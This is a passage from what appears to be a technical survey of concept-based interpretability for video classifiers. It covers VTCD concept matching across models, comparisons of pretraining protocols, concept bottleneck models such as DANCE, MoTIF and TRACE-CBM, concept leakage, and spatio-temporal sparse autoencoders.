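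Kowal and colleagues use the term "Rosetta concept" for a concept that several models share. To find such concepts, they ran all four models on videos from two SSv2 classes, "rolling something across a flat surface" and "dropping something behind something". TCOW must be given an object to follow, so they marked the most conspicuous one in the first frame by hand.

The features of two models can't be compared number by number, because each model arranges its features in its own way. Kowal and colleagues compare where the concepts appear instead. VTCD gives every concept a mask $B$ that marks its patches in the videos. For a set of $D$ concepts, one from each model, the overlap score is

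$$R = \frac{|B^1 \cap \dots \cap B^D|}{|B^1 \cup \dots \cup B^D|}.$$

The score is 1 if the masks are identical and 0 if no patch belongs to all of them. It falls quickly as models are added. For example, if four concepts each cover 100 patches, and all four share 50 of them but don't otherwise overlap, the masks cover 250 patches in total and the score is 0.2.

Scoring every combination would take too long, since even 100 concepts per model would give 100 million sets of four. Kowal and colleagues keep only the most important 15% of each model's concepts. They then score pairs, triples and sets of four, dropping concepts with no match above 0.15 at each stage. They also examine the remaining pairs and triples, since a concept that only two models share can still be interesting.

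The search found 40 four-way matches with an average score of 17.1%, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets of four. Kowal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the matches are significant. But the filter keeps only matches that score above 15%, so their average had to be far above 0.6%. A better test would count how many matches pass the filter by chance, for example after pairing one model's masks with another model's masks for different videos.

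The 40 matches may also represent fewer than 40 different concepts, since several heads can carry the same one. If one object-tracking concept appeared in two heads in each of three models and in five heads of the fourth, it alone would produce 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 = 40 matches. Concepts that mark a fixed part of the picture could also match easily, because they cover the same region in every video. Running VTCD on untrained copies of the four networks would show how many of these matches depend on training.

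### What the four models share and where they differ

Kowal and colleagues examined the matches at different depths. In the early layers, all four models divide the video into connected regions of space and time. In the middle layers, they locate and follow individual objects. Concepts in the deeper layers concern events, such as one object disappearing behind another.

The differences are more useful for choosing a protocol. Every model except TCOW has concepts that follow hands. Three models pick out a container before an object falls into it, and two follow the object in the hand until the person drops it. Kowal and colleagues single out InternVideo as the exception for these event concepts, noting that it learned mainly from images and does little to model changes over time.

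Kowal and colleagues also averaged the importance of the concepts in each layer of TCOW and the supervised VideoMAE. Layers 6 and 12 mattered most in VideoMAE, while in TCOW layer 3 mattered most by a wide margin and the last layer mattered least. They attribute this to the models' tasks, because following an object depends on positions and objects, which the early and middle layers represent, while telling similar actions apart requires the detailed concepts of the last layers. A developer who searches only the last layer for unwanted concepts could therefore miss most of what a tracking model uses.

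Synthetic data may have kept TCOW from learning about hands, since its training videos presumably contain none. But TCOW is also the only one of the four models that learned to follow objects and the only one that receives an outline as input, and it had the fewest training videos. Any of these differences could be the reason. InternVideo differs from the two VideoMAE models in both its data and its objective, so either could explain its weaker event concepts.

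A concept's presence supports a firmer conclusion than its absence. The self-supervised VideoMAE was trained without action labels but still has concepts for containers, so a model doesn't need labels to learn such concepts, though labels may still make a difference.

The importance filter also complicates the comparison because it measures importance differently in each model. For the self-supervised VideoMAE, a concept is important if masking it makes the hidden parts of the video harder to fill in. For InternVideo, Kowal and colleagues measured importance by the match between the video and the name of the action. A concept missing from the shared list may therefore exist in every model but matter to only some of the training tasks.

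### Testing the tracking concepts on DAVIS'16

Kowal and colleagues tested the object concepts on DAVIS'16, a benchmark for outlining the main object in a video. They left out TCOW, which had been trained for a similar task. Using the training videos, they found the heads whose concepts best overlapped with the true outlines. For each validation video, they ran VTCD on those heads, chose the concept that best fitted the object's outline in the first frame, and followed that concept through the rest of the video.

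The resulting masks are coarse because each patch covers many pixels. In a second version, Kowal and colleagues used a box around the mask and two points near its centre to prompt SAM, a model that outlines whatever object a user points to. The scores are the average overlap with the true outlines.

| Model | VTCD alone | VTCD with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised VideoMAE | 45.0% | 68.1% |
| Supervised VideoMAE | 43.1% | 66.6% |
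| InternVideo | 45.8% | 68.0% |

All three models have usable tracking concepts, although none was trained to outline objects. The scores are weak evidence of which protocol is best, because the models lie within 2.7 points of each other without SAM and within 1.5 with it, and adding SAM changes which one comes first. Most of the difference between the columns comes from SAM's own ability to find an object's edges. InternVideo does as well as the others here despite its weaker event concepts, so a good result on one downstream task doesn't guarantee that a model has the concepts another task needs.

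The two VideoMAE models come closest to a controlled comparison because they share an architecture and a dataset. The one trained on labels scored 1.9 points lower, or 1.5 with SAM. But with only one model of each kind, a difference this size could come from random initialization.

### Comparisons that hold most of the protocol fixed

In *Uncovering the Hidden Dynamics of Video Self-supervised Learning under Distribution Shifts*, Sarkar, Beirami and Etemad (2023) compared six ways of learning from unlabelled videos, along with ordinary training with labels. They trained their own models on Kinetics videos instead of downloading trained ones. For the six methods without labels, they kept the encoder, batch size and maximum number of training epochs the same.

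The six methods fall into three families. SimCLR and MoCo are contrastive, which means they train a network to give similar features to two clips from the same video and different features to clips from different videos. BYOL, SimSiam and DINO train only for similar features within a video, and use other safeguards to stop the network from giving every video the same features. The third family is MAE, the approach VideoMAE uses.

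The tests included Mimetics, the set of mimed actions without the usual places and objects. The table gives accuracy on its 50 classes and on normal clips of the same classes. "Frozen" means that only a simple classifier on top of the fixed features was trained on the labels, and "fine-tuned" means that the whole network was.

| Pretraining | Frozen, normal clips | Frozen, Mimetics | Fine-tuned, normal clips | Fine-tuned, Mimetics |
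|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 66.3% | 15.0% | 78.1% | 19.0% |
| SimCLR | 71.7% | 14.9% | 81.8% | 19.1% |
| MoCo | 74.0% | 15.0% | 81.8% | 20.5% |
| BYOL | 71.8% | 14.4% | 80.8% | 21.1% |
| SimSiam | 67.9% | 13.8% | 78.2% | 19.0% |
| DINO | 68.7% | 13.0% | 78.8% | 19.0% |
| MAE | 56.4% | 12.3% | 81.4% | 26.0% |

After fine-tuning, MAE was the best method on Mimetics by almost five points, but its accuracy on normal clips was slightly below that of SimCLR and MoCo. A developer who chose by normal accuracy would have picked a model that does worse when the place is missing. With frozen features, MAE came last on both sets, so the ranking of protocols can reverse between pretraining and the finished classifier. On an easier ten-class version, MAE lost its advantage and tied with BYOL and training with labels at 41.2%.

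Sarkar and colleagues explain the result by what each method trains the model to do. SimCLR and the other two-clip methods take their clips from different moments of a video, so training favours features that stay the same over time. MAE trains the model to reconstruct what happened at each moment. To check this explanation, they grouped videos of toys using each model's frozen features. MAE and training with labels separated the toys' movements much better than the other methods, but separated different toys worst when nothing moved.

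The same features can help in another test. On synthetic videos filmed from above, classifiers on frozen features reached 42.4% with SimCLR, 37.8% with MAE and 28.5% with supervised training. Contrastive methods generally performed best on new camera angles. No method was best under every type of change, so a developer has to predict which one the model will encounter.

The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because MAE received one clip of 32 frames during pretraining while the two-clip methods received two of 16. Longer clips might account for part of MAE's advantage with movement. The tests also measure accuracy, so they show that a model depends on the usual setting but not which part of the setting it depends on.

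Kowal compared concepts directly in his dissertation, though for still images. He counted the concepts in several layers of ResNet50, a common image classifier, after three kinds of training: ordinary training with labels, SimCLR, and training on images redrawn in various styles. Averaged over 50 classes, SimCLR and training on redrawn images both produced fewer concepts in the early layers than ordinary training. Kowal thinks this is because redrawing an image changes its textures and SimCLR's augmentation changes its colours, so the networks learn to rely less on those features.

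The redrawn images give the cleaner comparison, since SimCLR changes the augmentation and also drops the labels. But a count doesn't show which concepts disappeared. Kowal looked at the concepts themselves when he compared two architectures on the class "tow truck". More than half of ResNet50's concepts in the later layers showed mainly background, compared with only one concept in MViT, a transformer. This kind of result is more useful for debugging than a count, although it comes from one class and doesn't measure how much either model relied on the background.

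### V-JEPA and the limits of public checkpoints

V-JEPA, a newer family of video models, also learns by filling in hidden parts of a video, but it predicts their features instead of their pixels. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) hypothesises that predicting features favours temporal structure, while reconstructing pixels, as VideoMAE does, favours visual detail. If that is right, a developer who wants a model to recognise the throw should prefer V-JEPA's objective.

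Some recent measurements fit this expectation. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports how well simple classifiers could predict three properties of a video from the frozen features of four models. SigLIP is an image model, and ViCLIP was trained on videos with text.

| Property | V-JEPA | VideoMAE | ViCLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 80.8% | 65.1% | 56.9% | 65.3% |
| Speed | 81.2% | 76.8% | 70.3% | 73.5% |
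| Direction of motion | 98.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% | 97.4% |

V-JEPA is clearly better at telling whether a video runs forwards or backwards, while VideoMAE does no better than the image model. The last row is weak evidence about motion, because the object's starting position is enough to predict its direction. A test for a wanted concept needs to check for static cues like this, because a model could otherwise use them to pass.

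These figures don't show whether the training objective caused the difference. According to *Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (2025), the public V-JEPA models were trained on HowTo100M, several versions of Kinetics, and SSv2. The large VideoMAE model in *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant* (2026) was trained only on Kinetics. If *V-JEPA-LM* used the same VideoMAE weights, V-JEPA's advantage could come from SSv2, whose labels often depend on frame order.

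Comparisons "under the same protocol" usually don't remove this problem. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) uses the phrase to mean that the models were tested the same way, not that they were trained the same way. Its largest model did better than other encoders on motion tasks and about as well on appearance tasks, but it was also trained at a higher resolution than the smaller versions. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) deliberately uses the largest V-JEPA model available. That makes sense for testing what the best current model can do, but it makes size another possible cause of any difference in results.

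*Factorized Latent Dynamics for Video JEPA* (2026) has a more suitable design. It trains small V-JEPA models with different extra objectives added to the basic one and compares how well the models distinguish motions. Small models take little enough compute to train in many versions, but the best objective may be different for a large model.

Even if a protocol produces more motion features in a controlled comparison, the finished classifier may not use them. When Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich erased features from V-JEPA 2, removing the motion features reduced its accuracy on SSv2 less than removing the others did. A comparison of protocols should therefore measure how much the classifier relies on each concept, as well as whether the concept is present.

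### A procedure for choosing a protocol

None of these studies chooses a training protocol by the concepts it produces. The following procedure combines parts of their methods, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The example is a classifier that should recognise baseball by the throw, not the lawn.

1. **Name the wanted and unwanted concepts before training.** Running VTCD on an existing model can add cues that nobody expected.
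2. **Fix the data and the architecture, and vary one element**, such as the objective. Clip length, augmentation and schedule should stay the same wherever the methods allow it.
3. **Train several models per protocol**, each from a different random starting point, and fine-tune them all on the same labels.
4. **Measure the importance of the same concepts in every model.** For the lawn, this could mean outlining it in a set of test videos, masking the features inside the outline, and recording how many points of accuracy each model loses. This gives every model the same regions and the same unit, which the comparison of the four transformers lacked.
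5. **Confirm the result on shifted data**, such as clips with swapped backgrounds. A model that relies less on the lawn should make fewer mistakes when a violinist stands on it.
6. **Check the task the model is for**, on videos that played no part in the choice.

The third step matters because importance scores can vary between runs. Suppose that masking the lawn costs three models from protocol A 9, 12 and 15 points, and three from protocol B 6, 8 and 10 points. The averages are 12 and 8, so B looks better. But someone who trained one model of each kind could have found anything from a nine-point advantage for B to a one-point advantage for A. With standard deviations $s_A = 3$ and $s_B = 2$ and $n = 3$ models each, the standard error of the difference is

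$$\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n} + \frac{s_B^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{9}{3} + \frac{4}{3}} \approx 2.1.$$

The four-point difference is less than twice this error, too small to rely on with so few models. With twelve models per protocol and the same spread, the error would fall to about one point, and a four-point difference would be convincing.

The comparison has to measure the importance of the throw as well as the lawn, because a protocol can reduce the lawn's importance by producing a worse classifier, which has less accuracy to lose. The better protocol lowers the importance of the lawn while keeping or raising that of the throw. Fine-tuning has to come before the measurement because it can change how the protocols rank, as it did when MAE moved from last place to first on Mimetics.

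The last two steps guard against choosing a model that does well only on the concept test. *How Severe Is Benchmark-Sensitivity in Video Self-Supervised Learning?* (Thoker, Doughty and colleagues) compared nine self-supervised methods in over 500 experiments on seven datasets and six tasks, and concluded that the usual benchmarks are poor indicators of how well these methods generalise. Scores on the shifted data can also mislead if a developer keeps adjusting the protocol until they improve. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this by tuning their methods only on normal validation clips.

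Varying one element at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of elements. In the earlier experiments on static and dynamic information, training on SSv2 led FastOnly to encode more dynamic than static information, while SlowOnly still encoded mainly static information. A developer who had tested the dataset only with SlowOnly would have underestimated its effect. Testing two datasets with two architectures would reveal this, but it takes four sets of training runs instead of two.

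Many developers can't afford to train video models repeatedly and have to choose among published ones. They can skip the second and third steps, because choosing a model doesn't require knowing why it has its concepts. They only need to measure the candidates on their own task and on shifted data, though they can't infer from the results how to train the next model.

Kowal argues in his dissertation that finding an unwanted concept and then designing training to avoid it has worked before. After researchers found that image networks relied more on texture than on shape, others proposed new training data and regularisation (extra terms or constraints in training) to correct this. His proposals for future work would make the fourth step easier. One is to learn a single space of concepts for several models, which would remove the need to match separately discovered concepts by their overlap.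 Another is a video dataset that labels static and dynamic concepts and tracks them through time. Existing video datasets rarely have such labels. Outlining a lawn is fairly simple, but masking a throw requires deciding which patches belong to it at each moment.

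## Classifiers read through a list of concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids this decision, because it gives the whole video a score $z_j$ for each concept on a list and then computes the label from those scores alone. The score for a label $k$ is a weighted sum,

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\, z_j,$$

and the model predicts the label with the highest total. The product $W_{kj} z_j$ is the contribution of concept $j$ to label $k$. Setting $z_j$ to zero removes exactly this amount from the total, so ranking the concepts doesn't take the thousands of random masking trials that a video transformer needs.

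Suppose a video shows someone practising a volleyball serve on a tennis court, and a classifier has two concepts and two labels.

| Concept | Score | Weight for "tennis" | Contribution to "tennis" | Weight for "volleyball" | Contribution to "volleyball" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis court | 0.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | | | 3.5 | | 2.0 |

The classifier predicts "tennis" because the court outweighs the serve. Deleting the court by setting its score to zero lowers "tennis" to 0.8, so the classifier predicts "volleyball", which scores 2.0.

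A concept's contribution to one label can mislead, so the difference between its contributions to two labels is more informative. The serve adds 0.8 to "tennis" but 2.0 to "volleyball", so it lowers the score for "tennis" by 1.2 relative to "volleyball". Adding the same number to the serve's weight for every label would change all its contributions without changing any prediction.

Deleting the court can also cause new errors. A real tennis serve could have the same two scores, 0.9 and 0.8, and without the court the classifier would label it "volleyball" too. The classifier relied on the court to tell the two serves apart because the list has no other concept, such as a racket, that could distinguish them. Someone who wants to delete a concept for all videos may therefore have to retrain the remaining weights.

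### Motion, objects and scenes in DANCE

*Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces DANCE, a classifier of this kind for human actions. Its concept list has separate sections for motion, objects and scenes, so a user can see whether the model recognises a baseball swing by the twist of the torso, the helmet or the field.

Movements are hard to put into words, so DANCE represents them as sequences of body poses. Lee and colleagues obtained the motion concepts in four steps:

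1. A program finds keyframes by comparing the pixels of successive frames, and cuts a short clip around each one.
2. A pose estimator locates the person's joints in every frame of the clip. Sequences with uncertain joints or sudden jumps drop out.
3. A clustering algorithm groups similar pose sequences from all the training videos. Each group is a motion concept.
4. A training video counts as containing a motion concept if at least one of its clips belongs to the group.

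For the objects and scenes, the researchers asked GPT-4o which objects commonly appear in each action and where the action usually takes place. They removed long phrases, near-duplicates and phrases too similar to the action's name. A model that compares videos with text then rated how well each phrase fits each training video, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

A pretrained video network, which stays fixed throughout training, turns each video into features $x$. Lee and colleagues first train a concept layer to predict the concept labels from these features as weighted sums, $z = W_C x$. They then fix this layer and train the weights $W$ that connect concepts to actions. A penalty pushes many of these weights to zero, which keeps the explanations short.

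The table compares DANCE with a classifier that uses the same video network but no concepts, and with a bottleneck that uses DANCE's object and scene concepts but describes motion in words. Penn Action and HAA-100 are two more collections of human action videos.

| Classifier | KTH | Penn Action | HAA-100 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concepts | 89.7% | 97.8% | 73.5% | 88.4% |
| Motion described in words | 89.9% | 97.7% | 65.3% | 83.7% |
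| DANCE | 91.1% | 98.1% | 70.7% | 87.5% |

DANCE was slightly more accurate than the classifier without concepts on two datasets, and 2.8 and 0.9 points less accurate on the other two. The pose concepts are a good part of the reason it came this close, since describing motion in words instead lowered its accuracy by 5.4 points on HAA-100 and 3.8 on UCF101.

People also found the pose concepts easier to understand. When they rated how well a concept matched the movements in a set of videos, pose concepts averaged 4.3 out of 5 and verbal descriptions by GPT-4o averaged 2.3. In another survey, participants preferred DANCE's explanations to those of VTCD, the method that finds concepts as tubelets, in more than 70% of answers. But they judged which explanation helped them understand a prediction, and could not tell whether the explanation was correct.

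One example suggests that the motion scores depend on the order of the frames. When Lee and colleagues reversed a video of a full-body bow, DANCE changed its answer to "burpee", and a movement resembling standing up was among the top concepts.

### Editing DANCE on changed backgrounds

In a real case like the invented example, DANCE labelled a cricket shot as a table tennis shot, largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club". When Lee and colleagues set this concept to zero, the motion concepts had the most influence and the label changed to "cricket shot". This shows that a user can find and remove the cause of a mistake, though the evidence is a single, selected video.

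Their larger experiment used the UCF101 version of SCUBA, the test that puts people on new backgrounds. Here they gave more weight to motion instead of deleting a background concept. For "volleyball spiking", the model detected a suitable motion concept, but the concept had a weight of zero and so didn't affect the prediction. Raising the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one, and accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.5%. Lee and colleagues report a rise from 77.7% to 82.0% for changes that also covered golf and tennis swings. The two results have different starting points, so their gains can't be added together.

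The penalty on the weights probably explains the zero. In ordinary training videos, spikes and volleyball courts appear together, so either concept predicts the label, and using both adds a larger penalty than using one. The penalty shortens the explanation, but it can leave the classifier with no other concept to use when the court is missing.

Lee and colleagues appear to have chosen the new weights by looking at mistakes on the same test they used to measure the gain. A fair estimate would need new videos, and also normal ones, where the extra weight might cause new mistakes. Fioresi and colleagues had also found that this version of SCUBA left some of the original background around the person. The experiment does show that the fixed network had recognised the movement in many of these clips, so the fault was in the last layer and could be corrected without retraining the network.

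### Concepts located in time

DANCE gives one score per concept for the whole video. In *Concepts in Motion*, Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) introduced MoTIF, which scores every concept in each window of the video, typically 16 frames long. To build the list of concepts, they gave Qwen 3, a model that accepts images and text, sampled windows from the training videos together with the class label. Qwen 3 listed the objects and actions it recognised. A CLIP-type model then compares each window with each phrase on the list.

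MoTIF lets every concept combine its own scores from different windows through attention. Ordinary attention would also mix the concepts with each other, after which a contribution would no longer belong to any one of them. A linear classifier gives each window $t$ a score $\ell_{t,k}$ for every label $k$, and MoTIF pools these over time:

$$\ell_k = \tau \log \sum_t e^{\ell_{t,k}/\tau}.$$

This works like a soft maximum, so a few windows with strong evidence can determine the label. A smaller temperature $\tau$ gives the strongest window more influence. A user can see which concepts contributed and in which windows.

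The table compares MoTIF with a bottleneck that averages over all windows, and with a video model that uses no concepts. Breakfast is a collection of long videos of people preparing food.

| Classifier | Breakfast | HMDB51 | UCF101 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts averaged over time | 75.8% | 77.8% | 97.5% | 33.6% |
| MoTIF | 87.5% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 40.4% |
| VideoMAE V2, no concepts | | 88.1% | 99.6% | 76.8% |

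Locating concepts in time helps most on Breakfast, where the videos have several stages. On SSv2, MoTIF remains 36 points behind VideoMAE V2. Letting attention mix the concepts raised accuracy on SSv2 by up to 10.1 points, but made the explanations worse. In an archery clip, for example, "frown" and "face" became the most important concepts.

MoTIF also scored far higher than DANCE on UCF101 (98.0% versus 87.5%), mostly because of its underlying network. With a smaller CLIP model, MoTIF reached 88.5% on UCF101 and only 61.3% on HAA-100, where DANCE scored 70.7%.

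Knab and colleagues shuffled the windows of the test videos to see whether MoTIF uses the order of events. On artificial sequences that differ only in their order, accuracy fell from 87.0% to 21.1%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. On real videos it fell only slightly, by at most 0.2 points on UCF101, 2.1 on Breakfast and 2.8 on HMDB51, and by about 3 points on SSv2. MoTIF can therefore learn to use order but mostly doesn't need it. A concept called "pouring" may respond to a jug above a glass as much as to the act of pouring. But shuffling windows leaves the frames inside each window in order, so MoTIF may still use brief movements.

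Knab and colleagues then deleted the concepts with the largest contributions and counted how many predictions stayed the same.

| Concepts deleted | Breakfast, largest contributions | Breakfast, random | HMDB51, largest contributions | HMDB51, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6% | 97.2% | 60.3% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 95.0% | 37.4% | 95.9% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 90.9% | 14.2% | 92.6% |

About half of the predictions on Breakfast depended on a single concept. If that concept is spurious, the prediction has little else to support it. The size of this effect is more informative than its existence, because removing the largest terms of a sum was bound to matter more than removing random ones.

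Edits can also fix mistakes. In one UCF101 video, MoTIF predicted "shaving beard" instead of "applying lipstick", mainly because of the concept "barber chair". Setting this concept to zero corrected the prediction. According to Knab and colleagues, the concept had activated because the person was seated, so its score was itself wrong. In an SSv2 video, deleting "pouring" from only the first window changed the prediction from "pretending to scoop something up" to the correct "scooping something up".

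They also took 30 mistakes from each of two datasets, all with the right label among the model's top five. Changing up to four concepts by hand corrected 80% on Breakfast and 83% on HMDB51. But the editors knew the right label, and raising a concept with a large weight for that label can produce it whatever caused the mistake. The repair rate therefore measures how easily a person can steer the model, but doesn't show how often the edited concepts caused the mistakes.

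### Forecasting with editable concepts

*Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to forecasting. Its model, TRACE-CBM, takes five 32-frame windows of a video and forecasts the activity in the next three. It forecasts the concept scores one window at a time and derives the activity from them, so a user can edit a concept that hasn't appeared yet.

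Each forecast score starts from the concept's previous value. The model then adds weighted contributions from up to 20 other concepts in the same window, up to 20 in the window before, and the activities it has just predicted. Editing one concept can therefore change other predictions. In one cooking video, lowering "filled mug" made "pouring milk" less likely and "pouring cereals" more likely. Lowering "ingredients mixed" as well made the model forecast "pouring cereals".

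Deleting a concept means something different here than in DANCE or MoTIF. TRACE-CBM keeps its concept scores $r_j$ between 0 and 1 and transforms them before weighting:

$$\ell_k = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj} \ln\frac{r_j}{1-r_j}.$$

A score of 0.5 contributes nothing. A score of 0.1 contributes −2.2 times the weight, and the size of the contribution grows without limit as the score approaches zero. Setting "tennis court" close to zero would therefore give the model strong evidence that there is no court, whereas setting it to 0.5 would withhold the information.

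Knab and colleagues measured how many initially wrong forecasts the edits corrected. They used BARISTA, which shows people preparing drinks, and two cooking datasets. The table groups the edits by what the editor knows.

| Information available to the editor | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts seen so far, five concept edits | 2.7% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Current activity, one edit to the activity | 3.3% | 35.3% | 23.3% |
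| Concept scores of the future video, five concept edits | 20.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |

Users can control the forecast through the concepts, but the automatic procedure seldom chose a helpful edit without knowing the future. A version of Qwen that saw the last observed window and the model's state, but not the future, corrected 10% to 13% of the mistakes. On average, though, its edits lowered the probability of the right activity. Telling the model which activity was under way corrected far more forecasts on the two cooking datasets.

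For the third window, TRACE-CBM's forecasts were more accurate than simply repeating the current activity on BARISTA (67.4% against 62.4%), but less accurate on Breakfast (42.9% against 75.0%) and MPII Cooking 2 (38.7% against 57.3%). This comparison favours repetition, which starts from the true current activity, while TRACE-CBM has to recognise it first. However, repetition can't predict a change, whereas TRACE-CBM was right in 16% to 21% of the cases in which the activity had changed. On BARISTA, 64.7% of the windows to be forecast have no labelled activity, so always answering "no activity" would do nearly as well as TRACE-CBM.

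### Leaking and missing concepts

Deleting a concept removes its influence only if no other concept's score contains the same information. Scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call "concept leakage". Information about a deleted concept can then still reach the classifier through the remaining scores.

DANCE's design leaves room for this. Its pose sequences contain no background, but they serve only to label the training videos. When DANCE classifies a video, it computes the motion scores from the same general features as the scene scores. If nearly every serve in the training data takes place on a court, the concept layer can learn to predict the serve partly from the court, for example as

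$$z_{\text{serve}} = m + 0.4\,c,$$

where $m$ measures the movement and $c$ the court. After someone deletes the "tennis court" concept, the court still adds $0.4\,c$ times the weight of the serve, and the explanation shows only a serve. The SCUBA experiment gives some reassurance, because the motion concept for spiking still responded after the background had changed. Measuring all the motion scores before and after a change of background would show how common the problem is.

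Long lists make leakage easier. The smaller CLIP model represents each picture with 512 numbers, and MoTIF's list for HMDB51 averaged 511 phrases with that model. Each concept score compares the picture with one phrase, so unless many phrases are combinations of others, the scores contain nearly all the information in the original 512 numbers. A classifier can then combine the scores to recover a cue that isn't on the list. A penalty on the number of weights makes this harder but doesn't prevent it.

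Knab and colleagues checked TRACE-CBM's lists, which have 128 concepts each, for phrases that give away the activity. Only one phrase, on the BARISTA list, shared words with a label. An automatic check of meaning flagged 7.8% of the concepts on that list, 1.6% on the Breakfast list and 5.5% on the MPII Cooking 2 list. These checks only examine the concepts' names, so they can't catch a concept whose score leaks the label.

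In a second check, Knab and colleagues tested whether the scores matched what was visible. They used Gemma, a model that accepts images, to label whether each concept appeared in a window, then calculated how often a window with the concept scored higher than one without it. Guessing would give 50%. The scores for observed windows reached 53% on BARISTA, 64% on Breakfast and 58% on MPII Cooking 2, and 75% on a smaller set labelled by one of the researchers. Gemma's labels agreed only moderately with that researcher's, so they may make the scores look worse than they are. Even so, a contribution from "coffee grinder" is weak evidence that the video showed a coffee grinder.

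Replacing the concept lists made for each dataset with one general list changed the accuracy of recognising the current activity by at most 2.5 points, and accuracy rose on MPII Cooking 2. General concepts may be just as relevant to these activities. But we would also expect this result if the scores carried much of the same information regardless of which concepts they were named after.

A list can also be too short. Knab, Marton and colleagues varied how similar two phrases could be before MoTIF dropped one. The figures are for the smaller CLIP model.

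| Similarity limit | Breakfast, concepts | Breakfast, accuracy | HMDB51, concepts | HMDB51, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 193 | 52.7% | 511 | 68.5% |
| 0.8 | 52 | 49.1% | 128 | 64.3% |
| 0.7 | 11 | 29.9% | 27 | 49.4% |

The longer lists may do better because they include more of the relevant concepts, or because they let through more information that the concepts don't describe. Accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, but testing an equally long list of unrelated words would help, because any accuracy that remained couldn't come from the words' meanings.

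The source of the list also limits which spurious concepts it can reveal. GPT-4o lists the places where an action typically happens, so its list will include a tennis court but probably not a broadcaster's logo or the hospital token on a chest X-ray. If the features contain such a cue, it can still influence the label through other concepts, and the user can't delete it because it isn't on the list.

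### Concepts from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder builds its list from the model's features, so it can find cues that nobody thought to name. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026), in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to VideoMAE and to DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 describes each of 256 patches in 16 frames with 768 numbers. For each patch, the autoencoder rewrites these numbers, $x$, as scores for 6,144 dictionary entries, of which at most 64 are active:

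$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e),\, 64\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

$W_e$ and $b_e$ compute a score for every entry, and $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned starting point. ReLU sets negative scores to zero, and TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one entry's direction in feature space. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and a small extra loss term revives entries the network has stopped using.

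The entries have no names, so a person has to work out what each one represents by looking at the videos that activate it. On SSv2, one entry responded to flat surfaces in videos of holding, pushing, pouring and dropping. Another responded to things being pushed off a table, mainly around the pushing hand.

To predict actions, Dokme and Vishwanath trained a probe, a linear classifier that takes the entries' scores as input. Its accuracy on SSv2 was 19.1% with DINOv2, compared with 17.4% for a probe on the original features. An entry's contribution is its weight times its score, as in DANCE.

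### Features that flicker

Because the autoencoder processes each patch of each frame separately, an entry can switch on and off even when the picture hardly changes. Suppose "hand" has the 64th-largest score, 0.31, and "racket" has the 65th, 0.30. If the two scores swap in the next frame, "hand" drops from 0.31 to zero and "racket" jumps from zero to 0.31.

Dokme and Vishwanath measured this flicker by the correlation between a feature's values in one frame and the next. The correlation averaged 0.435 for the original DINOv2 features and 0.277 for the autoencoder's entries, which is 36% lower. An entry for a tennis court may therefore be active in only some of the frames that show one. Deleting that entry would leave the court represented by other entries in the remaining frames.

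Smoothing the scores afterwards didn't solve the problem. It raised the correlation to 0.280 at best, and the probe's accuracy fell to between 7% and 8%. Dokme and Vishwanath therefore added a temporal contrastive loss to the training. It compares the entries active at position $i$ in frame $t$ with those in the next frame:

$$L_{\text{temp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,i})/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\,\text{sim}(z_{t,i},\, z_{t+1,j})/\tau}}.$$

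The similarity $\text{sim}$ is high when two patches activate the same entries to similar degrees. The loss falls when a patch resembles the one at the same position in the next frame more than it resembles the other patches in the batch. Without those other patches, the autoencoder could minimize the loss by giving every patch the same activations.

This raised the correlation to 0.299 and the probe's accuracy to 20.2%, recovering only about a seventh of the lost coherence. It also reduced the share of the features' variation that the dictionary could reconstruct from 45% to 32%. A version that also required the first fifth of the dictionary to reconstruct the features on its own reached a correlation of 0.462, above that of the original features, but reconstructed only 28% of their variation. Developers therefore have to balance the stability of the entries against how faithfully they reconstruct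 the features.

The loss also assumes that a position shows the same thing in consecutive frames. Dokme and Vishwanath note that this holds for most SSv2 videos, whose cameras are still, but less so for Kinetics. Even with a still camera, the assumption holds better for a table or a lawn than for a moving hand. Training may therefore favour stable entries for the background over those for the action. On Kinetics, the standard autoencoder lowered the probe's accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3%, and the temporal loss raised it to 30.5%.

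### A score that depends on the yardstick

Looking through thousands of entries takes too long, so researchers use an automatic score for how interpretable each one is. The monosemanticity score is the average similarity between the videos that activate an entry most. An entry that responds to one thing should get a high score. The score depends on how similarity is measured, and the usual procedure uses the features of the model under study.

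By this procedure, VideoMAE's entries scored about 0.97 and DINOv2's between 0.32 and 0.37. When Dokme and Vishwanath measured the similarity of the same videos with CLIP, both models scored between 0.67 and 0.68. The large difference therefore seems to have come from measuring similarity with each model's own features, rather than from VideoMAE being far easier to interpret. For example, if a model gives almost all videos similar features, any group of videos will look consistent.

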